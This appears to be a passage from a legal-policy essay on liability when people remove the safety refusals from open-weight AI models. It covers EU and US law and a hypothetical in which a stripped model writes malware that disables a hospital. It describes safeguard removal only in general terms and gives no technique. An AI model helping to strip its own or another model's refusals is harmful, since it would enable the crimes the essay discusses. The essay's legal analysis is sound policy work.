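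The computing threshold sensibly spares a company that adapts a model to its own documents from a large developer's duties. It is a poor test for safeguard removal, which can greatly change a model's behavior with very little computing. The Commission could argue that a model stripped of its safeguards has a significantly different systemic risk, regardless of how much computing the removal took. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the last word.

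Several definitions in the AI Act also leave out other people in the chain. In the amended text, placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity" (reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a hobbyist who uploads a model with its safeguards removed may not be covered. A "distributor" is someone who supplies an AI system, and a file of weights alone is arguably not an AI system, so people who redistribute weights may not be covered either. People who use AI systems for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, though criminal law still applies to them.

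Machine law does the opposite, because it places the heaviest duties on the people closest to the altered machine.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 is stricter. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and open-source systems are not exempt. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban applies to providers of general-purpose generative AI who fail to include reasonable safeguards. It is unclear whether a safeguard that anyone can remove in an afternoon counts as reasonable. If it doesn't, developers of open image models may have to keep the material a model needs to produce such images out of the training data.

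### Who pays for the harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets victims claim compensation for some kinds of harm, which the AI Act does not. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer.

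The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect a hobbyist who strips safeguards from models. A company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption. So does a business such as Venice.ai, which commissioned a stripped model for a commercial service. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so someone who loses money to a scam written with a stripped model could not recover it this way.

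In the United States, victims would rely mainly on state law, and courts are still deciding whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app. But Character.AI ran the app itself and could change its safeguards at any time, unlike the developer of an open-weight model.

### A stripped model and an injured patient

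Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that refuses to write malicious software. A hobbyist removes the safeguard and uploads the modified model, and a criminal uses it to write a program that shuts down a hospital in New York. A patient suffers lasting injury because treatment comes too late. The criminal is plainly responsible, but the police may never find them. The hobbyist may be anonymous or have no money, so the patient sues the company.

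If the court treats the model as a product, the developer is fairly clearly not liable for the model's design under *Robinson*, because the refusals worked on release and somebody else removed them. That holds even though removal was almost certain, since Reed-Prentice knew exactly what its customer was doing and was still not liable.

The patient could argue that the exception for products made to work without their safeguards applies. Developers publish weights partly so that people can alter them, and many licences allow it. But permission to adapt a model to a new language does not extend to removing its refusals, just as a guard that swings open for cleaning is not meant to stay open while the machine runs. The argument is stronger against a developer who supplies a separate safety filter that users can switch off, because such a filter is closer to the forklift's removable guard. Adjustable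 safeguards could therefore increase a developer's legal risk if the looser setting led to harm.

Or the patient could argue that the refusals were badly designed, like the plastic shield. This argument would work better in a case where a company retrained a model on harmless data and lost some of its refusals by accident, since developers know that this happens. The hobbyist removed refusals that were still working. The patient would probably also have to show that a better design was available, and no known method makes refusals hard to remove without serious drawbacks. Developers can filter some biological knowledge out of the training data, but filtering is much less promising for computer security.

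A warning would not have helped the patient, who never saw the model, or deterred the criminal, who chose it because its safeguards were gone. The duty to warn matters more for someone who builds an application on a model without knowing that its safeguards were removed, perhaps because a catalogue offered it by default. But the original developer cannot label a copy that somebody else publishes.

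If the hospital were in Germany, the patient could claim under the new directive, provided the developer released the model commercially after 9 December. The developer would argue that the model was not defective when it was released and that the hobbyist made it dangerous. The patient would reply that everyone expects safeguards to be removed. EU machine rules partly support the patient, because they have treated an easily bypassed guard as a fault in the machine for decades. But those rules rest on the assumption that manufacturers can build a guard that is hard to bypass, which developers of open-weight models have not managed to do.

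Open-weight models have no equivalent of the employer, and neither body of law makes up for that. Robinson could not sue his employer because workers' compensation covered such injuries, and German workers have statutory accident insurance. No comparable scheme exists for people harmed by a model whose safeguards have been removed, so if the developer isn't liable, the patient may get nothing from anyone involved in making or using the model.

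### Should developers have to foresee removal?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created such a duty by requiring developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from modified copies. Responsibility would have passed to someone who modified a model only after extensive retraining that cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't make them liable for what other people do with copies that have had their safeguards removed.

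Opponents of SB 1047 made much the same argument as the majority in *Robinson*. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that developers cannot predict every use of their models. Andrew Ng, also a computer scientist, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the application. This is a good argument about unusual uses, but removing safeguards is not unusual. Developers can be nearly certain that somebody will do it, even though they can't know who.

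Supporters of the bill, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, thought reasonable care was a modest demand on companies that spend so much on training. The dissenting judge in *Robinson* had similarly argued that someone who supplies a dangerous thing with strong reason to expect its misuse shares responsibility, like a person who hands a loaded gun to a child. But Reed-Prentice was selling to one customer whose plans it knew, and it could have refused the sale or fitted the $200 controls. The developer of an open-weight model supplies everyone at once and can't refuse only the few who will do harm.

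A duty to foresee removal could require developers to test a version of the model without its safeguards before release, and to withhold the weights or filter the training data if that version is too dangerous. It would not have to make them liable for every crime committed with such a version. A developer that had taken these steps carefully would have a defence, while one that had tested only the intact model would be in a weaker position. Honest users would bear part of the burden, because they would lose access to some models that a few other people might misuse.
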